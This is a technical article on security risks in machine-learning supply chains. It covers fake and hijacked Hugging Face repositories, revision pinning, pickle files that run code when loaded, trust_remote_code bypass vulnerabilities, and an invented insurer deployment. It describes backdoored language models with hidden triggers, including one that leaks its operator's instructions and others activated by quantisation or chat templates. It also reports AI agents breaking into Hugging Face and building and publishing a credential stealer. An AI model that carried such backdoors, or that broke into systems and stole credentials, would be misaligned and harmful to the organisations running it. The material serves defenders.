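# Security of model registries, model files and embedding stores in machine learning deployment

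## From a public model hub to a running service

Organisations that run machine learning models usually start from a model someone else trained. They download it from a public site, keep a copy, load it into a server and let their applications send it questions. Many also attach a database of their own documents, converted into numbers so software can search them by meaning. At each step, files or messages pass from one party's control to another's. An attacker who can alter or read them on the way may be able to run programs on the organisation's machines, steal credentials, change the model's answers or recover private text.

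A *model hub* is a public site where anyone can publish and download models. A downloaded model goes first into a *download cache*, a folder on the machine that fetched it. A careful organisation then copies the versions it has approved into a *model registry*, the store from which its own systems fetch models. An *inference server*, such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA Triton, loads a model from the registry and answers requests sent to the model. Staff and customers usually send these requests through an application, such as a chat page.

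### The hub and its owner

Hugging Face, a New York company founded in 2016, runs the largest model hub. In September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA counted more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications on it, with more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies. Hugging Face's own documentation lists over 2 million models, and 1.5 million each of datasets and applications. The dataset counts differ by a factor of three, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that model hubs receive billions of downloads a month, some of them through mirrors that companies keep for their own staff.

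NVIDIA published its count when it agreed, on 3 September 2026, to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised that the platform would stay open and that developers would not need NVIDIA hardware to use it. A year earlier, the founders had reportedly turned down $500 million from NVIDIA to stay independent (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*). The purchase has not closed. US Justice Department officials are asking whether it would let NVIDIA control a main distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies aimed to close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

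The sale matters to teams that deploy models because whoever runs the hub controls the publishers' accounts, the scanning of uploads and the records of who downloaded what. NVIDIA also makes Triton, so one company would both run the hub and supply software for serving the models downloaded from it. Heavy dependence on a single site also makes that site worth attacking. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

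### What a model download contains

A *model artifact* is any file shipped as part of a model. The largest artifacts hold the *weights*, the numbers that training produced. A chat model has billions of them. The other files are small and easy to overlook. For example, Hugging Face's *custom_generate_example*, a 1.99 GB demonstration repository, includes a 687-byte configuration file, a 605-byte list of added tokens, a 2.51 kB chat template and a folder of custom code for generating text.

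The configuration describes the model's layout, so that a software library can rebuild the model before loading the weights. The *tokenizer* splits text into tokens, the units the model processes. The *chat template* is a small program that takes a list of messages, each with content and a role such as "user", and joins them into the single string the model reads, adding markers to separate the speakers. Small formatting choices change the model's behaviour. For example, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an option that removes the marker ending the final message, which makes the model continue that message instead of starting a new one.

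Weights need a storage format, and loading them involves *deserialization*, which means rebuilding objects in memory from a stored file or network message. Three formats matter most here.

- *Pickle* is Python's general storage format. Its files contain instructions that run when a program reads them.
- *Safetensors*, which Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only numbers and their descriptions, with no instructions to run.
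- *GGUF*, from 2023, is a single-file format for running models locally. It holds weights, metadata and usually a chat template.

Attackers use some of the same tricks on models as on ordinary software, such as lookalike names and injected code. But a programmer who distrusts an open-source library can read its source, see which lines changed since the last version and rebuild the program. Nobody can read weights that way. A change that makes a model answer falsely on one subject looks like any other change in a very long list of numbers, and rebuilding the model would mean repeating its training, which few users can afford. Testing helps, but only on the questions that testers think to ask. Files that people take for data may also contain programs. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the formats in 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about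 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Chat templates are programs too, and some repositories add ordinary Python code that runs when a server loads the model. An engineer who thinks of all this as "downloading the weights" will probably take only the precautions suited to opening a data file, when installing software calls for different ones.

### From the cache to the server

A hub repository stores its history as a series of saved states, or commits, each with a 40-character identifier. A name such as "main" points to the newest commit. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, when a tool requests "main", the library finds the current commit, writes its identifier to a small text file, and stores each downloaded file under a name computed from the file's contents (a hash). If the caller doesn't specify a version, the cache lookup in Hugging Face's Python library defaults to "main",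 according to Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference*. A team that downloads "main" in March and again in June may therefore get two different models under the same name. A *revision pin* avoids this by referring to one exact version of a repository, usually by its commit identifier.

Many tools share this cache layout, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's own Transformers library, so one altered file can reach several programs on the same machine. The documented procedure for finding a cached file checks that the file exists under the right commit but does not recompute its hash. A process with write access to the folder could presumably change a file's contents without changing its name.

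A registry adds an approval step between the public hub and the servers. Someone fetches one pinned version of a model, tests it and records the approval. From then on, the servers fetch the model from the registry and have no reason to contact the hub. A cache of downloaded models is not a registry in this sense, because nobody has approved its contents.

### An example deployment

Later sections return to one invented case. An insurer uses vLLM on several machines to serve an *open-weight* chat model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published for download. Claims staff ask the model questions, and it answers using 2 million passages from the accident reports, doctors' letters, repair estimates and settlement notes in the insurer's claim files.

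Before anyone can ask a question, the insurer makes the passages searchable by running each one through an *embedding model*, also downloaded from the hub. The model outputs an *embedding*, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. The insurer keeps the embeddings in a *vector database*, which finds those nearest to a query.

Suppose an adjuster asks whether the company accepted liability for a burst pipe at a certain address.

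1. The application sends the question to the embedding model and receives 1,536 numbers, *q*.
2. The vector database looks for the passages whose embeddings *p* lie nearest to *q*. A common measure is cosine similarity, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
3. The application puts the best few passages and the question into a list of messages and sends it to the inference server.
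4. The server applies the chat template and the tokenizer, runs the model and returns an answer.

This arrangement, in which a language model answers from passages fetched when a question is asked, is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The whole collection contains 2,000,000 × 1,536, or about 3.07 billion, numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 12.3 GB, which fits on a cheap USB stick. This small size is a security concern because *embedding inversion* can reconstruct the original text or image from its embedding.

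### The trust boundaries

A *trust boundary* is a point where data passes between parties or components that should not trust each other, so someone has to check it. The insurer's deployment has at least eight. In the table, *code execution* means that the attacker can run programs of their choice on a machine, and *remote code execution* means that they can do so from another machine. *Egress* is network traffic leaving a machine or network.

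| Boundary | Who controls what crosses it | What an attacker could gain | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher to hub | Anyone who can write to the publisher's repository | A place in every later download | The publisher, by limiting accounts; the hub operator, by scanning uploads |
| Hub to cache and registry | The publisher and the hub operator | Code execution on the downloading machine, and any hub token on it | The insurer's platform team, before it approves a version |
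| Registry or cache to inference server | Anyone who can write to those stores | Code execution on the server, its credentials, altered answers | The platform team, by comparing hashes and refusing code from repositories |
| Application to inference server | Anyone who can reach the server's network port | Altered answers, hints of other users' prompts, an outage | The server's operators, with a filtering proxy in front of it |
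| One server machine to another | Any machine on the same network | Code execution, credentials, prompts in transit | The network team |
| Claim files to vector database | Claimants, repairers, doctors and staff | Altered answers | The application team, when it takes documents in |
| Vector database to application | Anyone who can query the database or copy its backups | Private text | The database administrators and the application team |
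| Server to the internet (egress) | Any program running on the server | A way out for stolen data | The network team |

The insurer has no control over the first of these. On Hugging Face, a company's repositories usually belong to an organisation account. Every member can contribute to them unless an administrator assigns a more limited role, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The number of people who can change the insurer's chat model therefore depends on how its developer has set those roles, and an attacker may need to steal only one of their passwords to change it.

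At the next boundary, the insurer can at least limit what a bad download could reach. A hub token, the credential that gives access to restricted models, is not needed after the download finishes. Intel's *Security*, a deployment guide, suggests giving the token to a short-lived container that fills the cache, so that the container serving the model never holds it and an intruder there can't steal it.

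vLLM has a setting that lets an operator refuse to run code from a model repository, but the refusal protects the server only if the software enforces it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* records a case in which it did not. (A *CVE* is a public identifier for a known software vulnerability, and the NVD is the US government's database of them.) From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, two of vLLM's model implementation files hardcoded the permission as "true". With those models, a malicious repository could execute code remotely on a server even if the operator had explicitly disabled repository code.

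An API key is not enough to protect the server from incoming traffic. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, the optional key covers only some of the server's endpoints. Others on the same port accept requests without it, including one that runs the model and one that replaces its weights. The guide also describes a leak between users who share a server. A prompt that starts with the same words as another user's recent prompt gets a measurably faster reply, so an attacker can test guesses about what others have asked. In the insurer's case, those opening words could include a claimant's name.

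The machines that share the work behind the server have even weaker protection. Messages between them are unencrypted by default, and the PyTorch component that carries part of this traffic accepts connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM can also spread work with Ray, a framework for running programs across many machines. When it does, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables, which often include passwords and tokens, to the other machines. The vLLM project recommends putting the machines on an isolated network, which makes the network team responsible for a boundary it may not know exists.

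The claim files are the only place where outsiders write directly into the system without attacking anything. A claimant's letter becomes a passage that may be included in a prompt, where the model processes it alongside the insurer's instructions. Hashes don't help here because the letter is exactly what its sender meant to send.

Every check in the table can also flag harmless items as harmful. The share of harmless items it flags is its *false-positive rate*. A scanner with a rate of 1%, run over 3 million models that were nearly all harmless, would raise about 30,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to review each one or start ignoring them.

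## Getting the intended model and following its copies

The insurer's servers fetch their chat model using only a name, such as "examplelab/chat-8b". The part before the slash is an account on the hub, belonging to a person or an organisation, and the part after it is a repository in that account. The name specifies a location, so the model the servers download depends on who controls the account at the time.

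### How a name becomes files

When a program loads a model by name, Hugging Face's Python library goes through roughly these steps.

1. It asks the hub for the repository with that name. If the owner has moved the repository, the hub redirects the request to the new address.
2. It picks a commit. Instead of the default, "main", a setting called *revision* can select another branch, a tag (a label such as "v1.0" that the publisher attaches to a commit) or one exact commit, according to Hugging Face's download guide.
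3. It downloads whichever of that commit's files the cache lacks, and gives the program a folder of links to the full set.

A commit identifier covers every file in the repository, so it can change even when the weights stay the same. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* shows an example cache where two commits of one model share a single 321 MB weight file and differ only in their README.

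No step checks who the publisher is. Hugging Face gives a badge to organisations that prove they control a web domain, but a missing badge is easy to overlook on the website, and a program that downloads by name gets no sign of it, as Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* points out. Only 199 of 6,243 organisations (about 3%) had a badge when *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted them. If the share is still nearly that low, you can tell very little about an account from a missing badge.

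### Lookalike models

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its real address on Hugging Face is "openai/privacy-filter", according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a fake at "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to the genuine documentation, except that the fake's instructions told users to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face took the repository down after HiddenLayer reported it.

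By then the fake had topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 displayed downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is stronger for the likes, since all but 10 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Outsiders can't inspect downloaders in the same way, so the main reason to doubt the download count is that the likes look fake. Even a genuine download may not have caused an infection, because people can download a repository without running anything in it, and this script did nothing harmful on Linux or a Mac. The download count is therefore not a usable estimate of infections. The episode does show that an attacker can make a day-old repository look popular, which is a good reason for the insurer not to choose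 models by popularity.

Pluto Security, another security company, reported a campaign in October 2026 that needed even less of a disguise. As Antipov (2026) recounts in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, an attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. If they allowed the repository's code to run, it installed software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The most popular fake contained no model, yet it displayed 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had flagged nothing.

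Pluto warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. Its estimate that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 supports this, since that seems very little for 28,000 servers. In one case, nine machines that probably belonged to a single cluster began mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the campaign's first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Pluto published its findings, a copy of the main fake was still online under another account. In a smaller case in November, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole credentials, and the same account was back under a new name within five hours. Hugging Face disabled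 all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog, the security company that found them, saw no sign of a real victim.

The insurer's best protection against fakes like these is to copy the model's full name, including the account name, from the developer's own website rather than pick it from search results or a trending list.

### Names that change hands

A repository name that was correct when someone typed it can later lead to a stranger's files. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then recreate the old repositories, and any program that still used the old names would download the replacements.

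How much warning users get depends on whether the original owner transferred the models before deleting the account. If the owner only deleted the account, requests for the model fail with a "not found" error (code 404) until the attacker recreates it, and someone may investigate. After a transfer, users see no interruption. Suppose a company buys ExampleLab, transfers the models to its own account and later deletes the ExampleLab account. After the transfer, the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new address (code 307), so everything keeps working and nobody updates their code. Once an attacker registers the old account name and creates a repository called "chat-8b" in it, the hub stops redirecting and serves the attacker's repository.

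Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services whose catalogues offer models from Hugging Face.

- On Google's Vertex AI, it found several models that Google still marked as verified although the accounts behind them no longer existed. It registered one of the names and uploaded a model that would open a connection back to its own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, Unit 42 gained control of a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.
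- On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave it the permissions of the machine serving the model, and with them a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment.

Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed several models with reusable names. A search of GitHub found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to such names.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it described no comparable change at either and wrote that the core issue remained. Its tests prove that the attack works, but it reported no case of criminals using it. The green tick on Vertex AI is still a useful cautionary example for buyers, because Google had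 checked the model once and then attached the result to a name.

### The insurer's case, by name and by pin

An attacker who takes over a live account doesn't need to wait for a deletion. Suppose the insurer tests examplelab/chat-8b on 3 March, when "main" points to a commit whose identifier begins 7c1e. On 10 June, an attacker steals an ExampleLab employee's password and adds a commit, f09a, with altered weights. Two days later, the insurer adds a fifth vLLM machine.

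**Loading by name.** The new machine requests "main", receives f09a and starts serving it. The other four still hold the March weights in memory, so an adjuster may get different answers to the same question depending on which machine handles it. Staff may not find this suspicious, because chat models vary their wording anyway. If one of the four restarts, the library detects that "main" has moved and downloads f09a there too. Within a few weeks of ordinary maintenance, all five machines will probably run the attacker's model, though nobody at the insurer has approved a model change since March.

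**Loading with a revision pin.** Every machine requests commit 7c1e, so none downloads the attacker's commit, even though it is in the repository. The attacker can still delete the repository, which leaves the fifth machine with nothing to download, and it fails to start. The insurer then has an outage but isn't running a stranger's model. The same happens if someone registers a deleted account name again, because the new repository has no commit 7c1e. Unit 42 recommends checking important models and then copying them to storage that the company controls, which avoids the outage as well.

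The pin works because the hub's version control system computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so an attacker can't in practice attach 7c1e to other files. A tag is less secure because whoever controls the account can move "v1.0" to a different commit. Even with a pin, the insurer relies on the hub to send the files that belong to the commit. An intruder in the hub's own systems might be able to send different ones, and the break-in of July 2026 shows that such intrusions happen. To detect a substitution, the insurer can record the SHA-256 hash of each file in March and compare it with the hash of the file that arrives later. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single byte produces a completely different result. A publisher's signature would also help the insurer check where the files came from.

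Many teams don't pin model versions. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic code checker over 200 open-source systems that use language models, and it flagged unpinned versions in 72 of them. They reviewed 23 of the warnings by hand, and 22 were correct. The count includes models accessed through a company's paid service as well as models from hubs, so the rate for downloaded models alone could be higher or lower.

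### What pinning costs

A team that pins a model to one version misses later improvements as well as malicious changes. Publishers keep editing their repositories after release. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) sorted these edits by topic, including configuration, software dependencies and licences. Some of them are fixes the insurer would want. If nobody is responsible for watching the repository, testing each new version and moving the pin, the insurer may run a version with a known fault for years.

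The embedding model needs its own version pin. A new version may produce quite different numbers for the same passage, so the insurer would have to recompute all 2 million stored embeddings before switching. Without a pin, the model could change overnight, and searches would return the wrong passages with no error message.

Pinning also doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious. A team that pinned Open-OSS/privacy-filter would have received the same malicious script every time. That script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what it did without touching the repository. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) uncovered a campaign in which the attacker hid malware in model files and later activated it with an altered chat template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging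 Face Hid a RAT* (2026) dates that update to 26 November. A version pinned before then would still have contained the malware, though not the template that activated it.

The fake Privacy Filter, Qwen2 and Llama models were all malicious from the start, so pinning would not have stopped any of them. The insurer should still pin each model to a commit, since this takes one line of configuration and protects against account takeovers and reused names. But most of the safety comes from the checks the insurer makes before choosing the commit.

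### How a bad model spreads through its copies

Few companies run a popular model exactly as its developer published it. If an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the weights of a well-known model, that behaviour could reach the insurer through several copies, each made by someone acting in good faith.

| Step | What happens | Does the original weight file's hash still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The developer's account publishes the altered weights | Yes |
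| Fine-tune | A second publisher trains the model further, for example on insurance texts | No |
| Quantised or converted copy | A third publisher rounds the weights to fewer bits, or saves them in another format | No |
| Mirror | Someone uploads that copy to a second hub | No, but it matches the copy one step earlier |
| Company cache | The insurer downloads the mirror's file | No, but it matches the mirror's |
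| Running service | vLLM loads the file into memory | There is no file to compare, only a record of what the server loaded |

Whether a fault survives each step depends on the type of fault. Saving a pickle file's weights as safetensors removes any code hidden in the pickle but preserves any changes to the weights.

Further training may weaken a hidden behaviour without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a model that leaked its operator's private instructions whenever the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one built from a clean original, so an ordinary test of its performance on the new task would not have revealed the backdoor. The experiment covered only one backdoor and one new task, and other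 combinations might give different results.

Quantisation can even activate a fault. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies an attack in which the model behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after someone rounds its weights. A team that tests only the original and then serves a quantised copy to save memory would miss this fault.

A conversion tool shared by many publishers is a particular danger because whoever controls it can alter every file that passes through it. The best-documented case, from 2024, involved a Hugging Face service meant to improve security by converting PyTorch models, which usually store their weights in pickle files, to safetensors. Anyone could request a conversion of any public repository by entering its name. The tool loaded the old file and saved a new one, which a bot called SFconvertbot submitted to the repository's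 owner as a proposed change.

To convert a pickle file, the tool first had to load it, which ran whatever instructions it contained. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes a test in which researchers submitted a model containing their own code. The code ran on the live service and contacted an outside server, while the service still produced a proposed change as usual. The bot's credential was stored in the same container. The researchers didn't take it, but an attacker could have stolen it and sent proposals to any repository in the bot's name. In a replica of the service, the researchers also showed that their changes to the running program persisted for the next visitor, so an attacker could have tampered with every model submitted afterwards.

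The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One was in a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads a month, whose owners had accepted no other proposed change. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model and did not show that anyone had attacked the service before. It told Hugging Face about the weakness before publishing, so that the company could close the tool or add safeguards, but reported no fix. A year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors software, had already listed the conversion program as open to arbitrary code execution. Running each conversion in a fresh container and keeping the bot's credential elsewhere would have blocked both attacks. The insurer can avoid relying on the service by converting a pinned original itself, on a machine that holds no passwords.

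### Finding the copies again

When someone discovers a bad model, its hash is the quickest way to find exact copies, whatever their names. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives an example from late November 2026, after Hugging Face had disabled the repositories that Düzgün reported. Cornelißen checked a similar model on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it was still available and had 173 downloads. Without downloading the model, Cornelißen requested its manifest, a short list of its files and their hashes, and found that one SHA-256 hash matched that of a known malicious file.

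The same search would have missed a copy that someone had requantised or fine-tuned, because either change gives the file a different hash. Hashing only the model's weights, rather than the whole file, would catch a copy converted losslessly to another format, but not a requantised or fine-tuned one. To find those, an investigator needs records of which model each file was derived from, and such records are mostly missing for GGUF files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that people share these files without signatures, build records or any history of who has handled them.

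Hugging Face lets publishers state which model theirs is based on. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used this information to look for descendants of 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as unsafe. They found 419 fine-tuned descendants, only 43 of which the database had flagged. They also found the flagged models' names in 5,040 GitHub repositories, 185 software packages and 1,239 Spaces, which are small applications hosted on Hugging Face.

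One of the flagged models classifies text by sentiment and has more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and 24 other models are derived from it. Only four of those derived models had switched to safetensors, while the rest kept the risky format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so users who looked them up would have seen no warning.

These numbers measure exposure, and actual harm could be much smaller. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model that appears most often in code is one Hugging Face made for automated tests. Code that names a flagged model may also never be run. The number of descendants, however, is probably too low, because it leaves out models whose publishers never filled in the label.

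## Model files and repositories that run code when loaded

Loading a model can run a stranger's code, even if the team has pinned the right version from the right account. The code may be inside a pickle weight file or in Python files that the publisher ships with the weights. It runs with all the permissions of the person or server that loads the model.

### How reading a pickle file calls a function

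In memory, a model is a set of Python objects that refer to one another. Pickle saves these objects as instructions for rebuilding them. To load the file, Python runs the instructions on a *stack machine*, a simple program that keeps its working values in a pile and adds or removes them at the top.

Kellas and colleagues give a harmless example, a library that keeps its weights in a separate file. When the library saves a model, it writes the name of a function, read_weights_to_tensor, and the name of the file this function should read into the pickle, instead of the weights themselves. (A tensor is a grid of numbers.) Slightly simplified, loading the pickle goes like this.

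| Step | Instruction | What Python does | The pile afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import | Finds the library's Model class, the pattern for such objects | Model class |
| 2 | Create | Takes the class and makes an empty model from it | Empty model |
| 3 | Import | Finds the function read_weights_to_tensor | Empty model, function |
| 4 | Add text | Adds the file name "weights.bin" | Empty model, function, "weights.bin" |
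| 5 | Call | Takes the top two items and calls the function with that file name | Empty model, tensor |
| 6 | Set state | Takes the tensor and stores it as the model's weights | Finished model |
| 7 | Stop | Returns the finished model to the program | Nothing |

The danger is in steps 3 to 5. Pickle does not restrict a model file to approved functions. Python looks up the function the file names, which can be anywhere in the Python code installed on the machine, and calls it with the argument the file supplies. Some standard functions pass text to the operating system as a command. If an attacker names one of these in step 3 and supplies a command in step 4, the command runs at step 5, before the loading program has a model to inspect. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

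Setting an object's state can also run code, because a class may define its own function for that job. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DITTO* that pickle instructions can also change objects outside the model that Python already holds in memory, including a lookup table that determines which function a later instruction fetches. A software update can't simply remove these abilities, because pickle needs most of them to rebuild complicated objects. Programmers have publicly warned about them since 2011.

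### How common pickle still is

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). The publishers of these models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Pickle's 9.3% share is not directly comparable with the 44.9% reported for March 2025, little more than a year earlier. The earlier study counted popular repositories of any age and identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories and tested doubtful files. Of 1,266 files that looked like pickle but had no scan result from Hugging Face, 580 turned out not to need pickle. The low figure still suggests that most publishers now choose another format for new models.

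People still use the old repositories, however. In March 2025, repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle file next to the new one.

The insurer's chat model probably comes in safetensors format. The insurer is more likely to encounter pickle files if it adds a small specialist model, such as one that finds damage in photographs of cars. Several popular libraries for image recognition, audio processing and text labelling still load pickle files.

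### Code shipped in the repository

Hugging Face's libraries include the code for many model designs, but a new design may need code that only its publisher has. The publisher can put that code in the repository as Python files and name them in the configuration. By default, the libraries are supposed to stop with an error instead of running it. The user can then read the files and try again with the *trust_remote_code* option set to true.

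The option is a yes or no setting. It doesn't record which files the user read or limit what the code in them can do. A user who sets it and loads the model by name also approves any code the publisher adds later. Zaban and Shani (2026) found in *FaceHugger* that the code can change even during a single load. If the publisher updates the repository partway through, some parts of Transformers fetch the configuration from one commit and the code from a newer one. The library prints a warning but runs the new code.

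### The AI agent that published a credential stealer

The malicious Llama model that JFrog found in November 2026 relied mainly on this option. According to ThreatRoundup, a new Hugging Face account published it on 24 November as "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was part of ARTEX, an attack tool driven by a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Earlier that month, the security company Check Point had described criminals using ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates (Ofonagoro, 2026).

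The malicious code had three ways to start. The configuration pointed to Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to escape from the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the template. With current versions of both, only the Python files would have worked, and only if the user had set trust_remote_code.

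Once running, the code collected passwords and keys from environment variables, along with the token that a container uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. It uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token embedded in the code, so the attacker didn't need a server. A firewall that lets a model server download from Hugging Face may well let the stolen data out too, so ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads to Hugging Face from such servers.

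Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the code published the agent's secrets, including its OpenAI key, a database password and a task list. The task list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of proxy connections. JFrog could tell from this leak that an agent had made the model.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours later, under its new name, it published "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning, and a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. The model's code searched for downloaded models and for the settings of several databases and messaging systems, which suggests that the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform.

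The case has no known victim, so it is weak evidence of how many people would fall for such a model. It does show that a team can't judge a repository by its weight files alone. If the insurer had applied a "safetensors only" rule just to weights, mistral-7b-utterance would have passed.

### When refusing repository code did not work

That attack needed the user's permission. Several flaws published in 2026 allowed code to run after the user had refused it.

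Three of them were in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Its download function read the configuration, looked for custom code and stopped if it found any that the user hadn't allowed. A later function then worked out separately which code to load, without checking for permission again. Any code that the download function missed and the later one found would run.

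- In CVE-2026-44827, the two functions handled an unset option differently, so a file with one particular name escaped the check. The model still worked normally.
- In CVE-2026-45804, the library fetched the configuration in one request and the other files in another. An attacker who changed the repository between the two, a gap of about 0.3 seconds, could add code after the check. Few downloads would fall in that gap, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could keep switching it back and forth until some did.
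- CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants. In one, the code came from a second repository that the check never looked at. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so the library never called the download function or its check.

The local-folder variants are a problem even for careful companies, because a company that copies approved models into its own registry may load them from a local folder. Pinning a revision would have closed the 0.3-second gap, since both requests would fetch the same commit, but it wouldn't have stopped the local-folder variants. Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code. It released that version almost three months before the researchers published their findings, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). For teams that can't upgrade,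 the advisory reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In diffusers* suggests searching local copies for unexpected Python files.

A flaw in the Transformers library let an attacker run code without putting a Python file in the model's repository. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, to the way the library read configuration files. The library copied every field into its internal settings, including private ones that publishers weren't meant to control. One of these selected the code for attention, the step in which the model weighs its input tokens against one another. If the field contained a repository's name, the library downloaded a Python package from that repository and ran it, regardless of the user's trust_remote_code setting. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers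 flaw enabled remote code*, notes that many organisations relied on that setting to limit the risk from untrusted models.

The attack worked only on machines that also had an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million of kernels. It argues that this concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because kernels is common on the servers that hold valuable credentials. The exposed machines may have been valuable targets, but their number was probably far closer to 1.7 million than to 232 million, although downloads are not a direct count of machines.

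Sources also differ on the affected versions. Pluto Security lists 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, while the public record in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists everything before 5.3.0. Pluto Security is probably right, because it identified the release that introduced the faulty code. Installing 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw in either case, but nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

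A separate Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), the library replaced the user's trust_remote_code setting with the value in the downloaded configuration. A publisher could therefore enable code from the repository to run even if the user had refused permission.

The insurer's server software, vLLM, had a simpler fault. One of its checks on what a model could load was an *assert*, a Python statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers mostly use asserts to catch their own mistakes during testing, and Python's optimised mode skips them to save time. On a server running in that mode, Python skipped the check, so a malicious model from the hub could run any code, according to NVD's entry for CVE-2026-41523.

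| Flaw | What the attack needed, besides a user loading the model | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827 | Nothing more | Fixed in 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-45804 | A first or forced download, no revision pin and exact timing | Fixed in 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44513 | Code from a second repository, or a model in a local folder | Fixed in 0.38.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | The kernels package | Fixed in 5.3.0 |
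| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | A LightGlue model | Affects 5.2.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | Python's optimised mode | Fixed in 0.22.0 |

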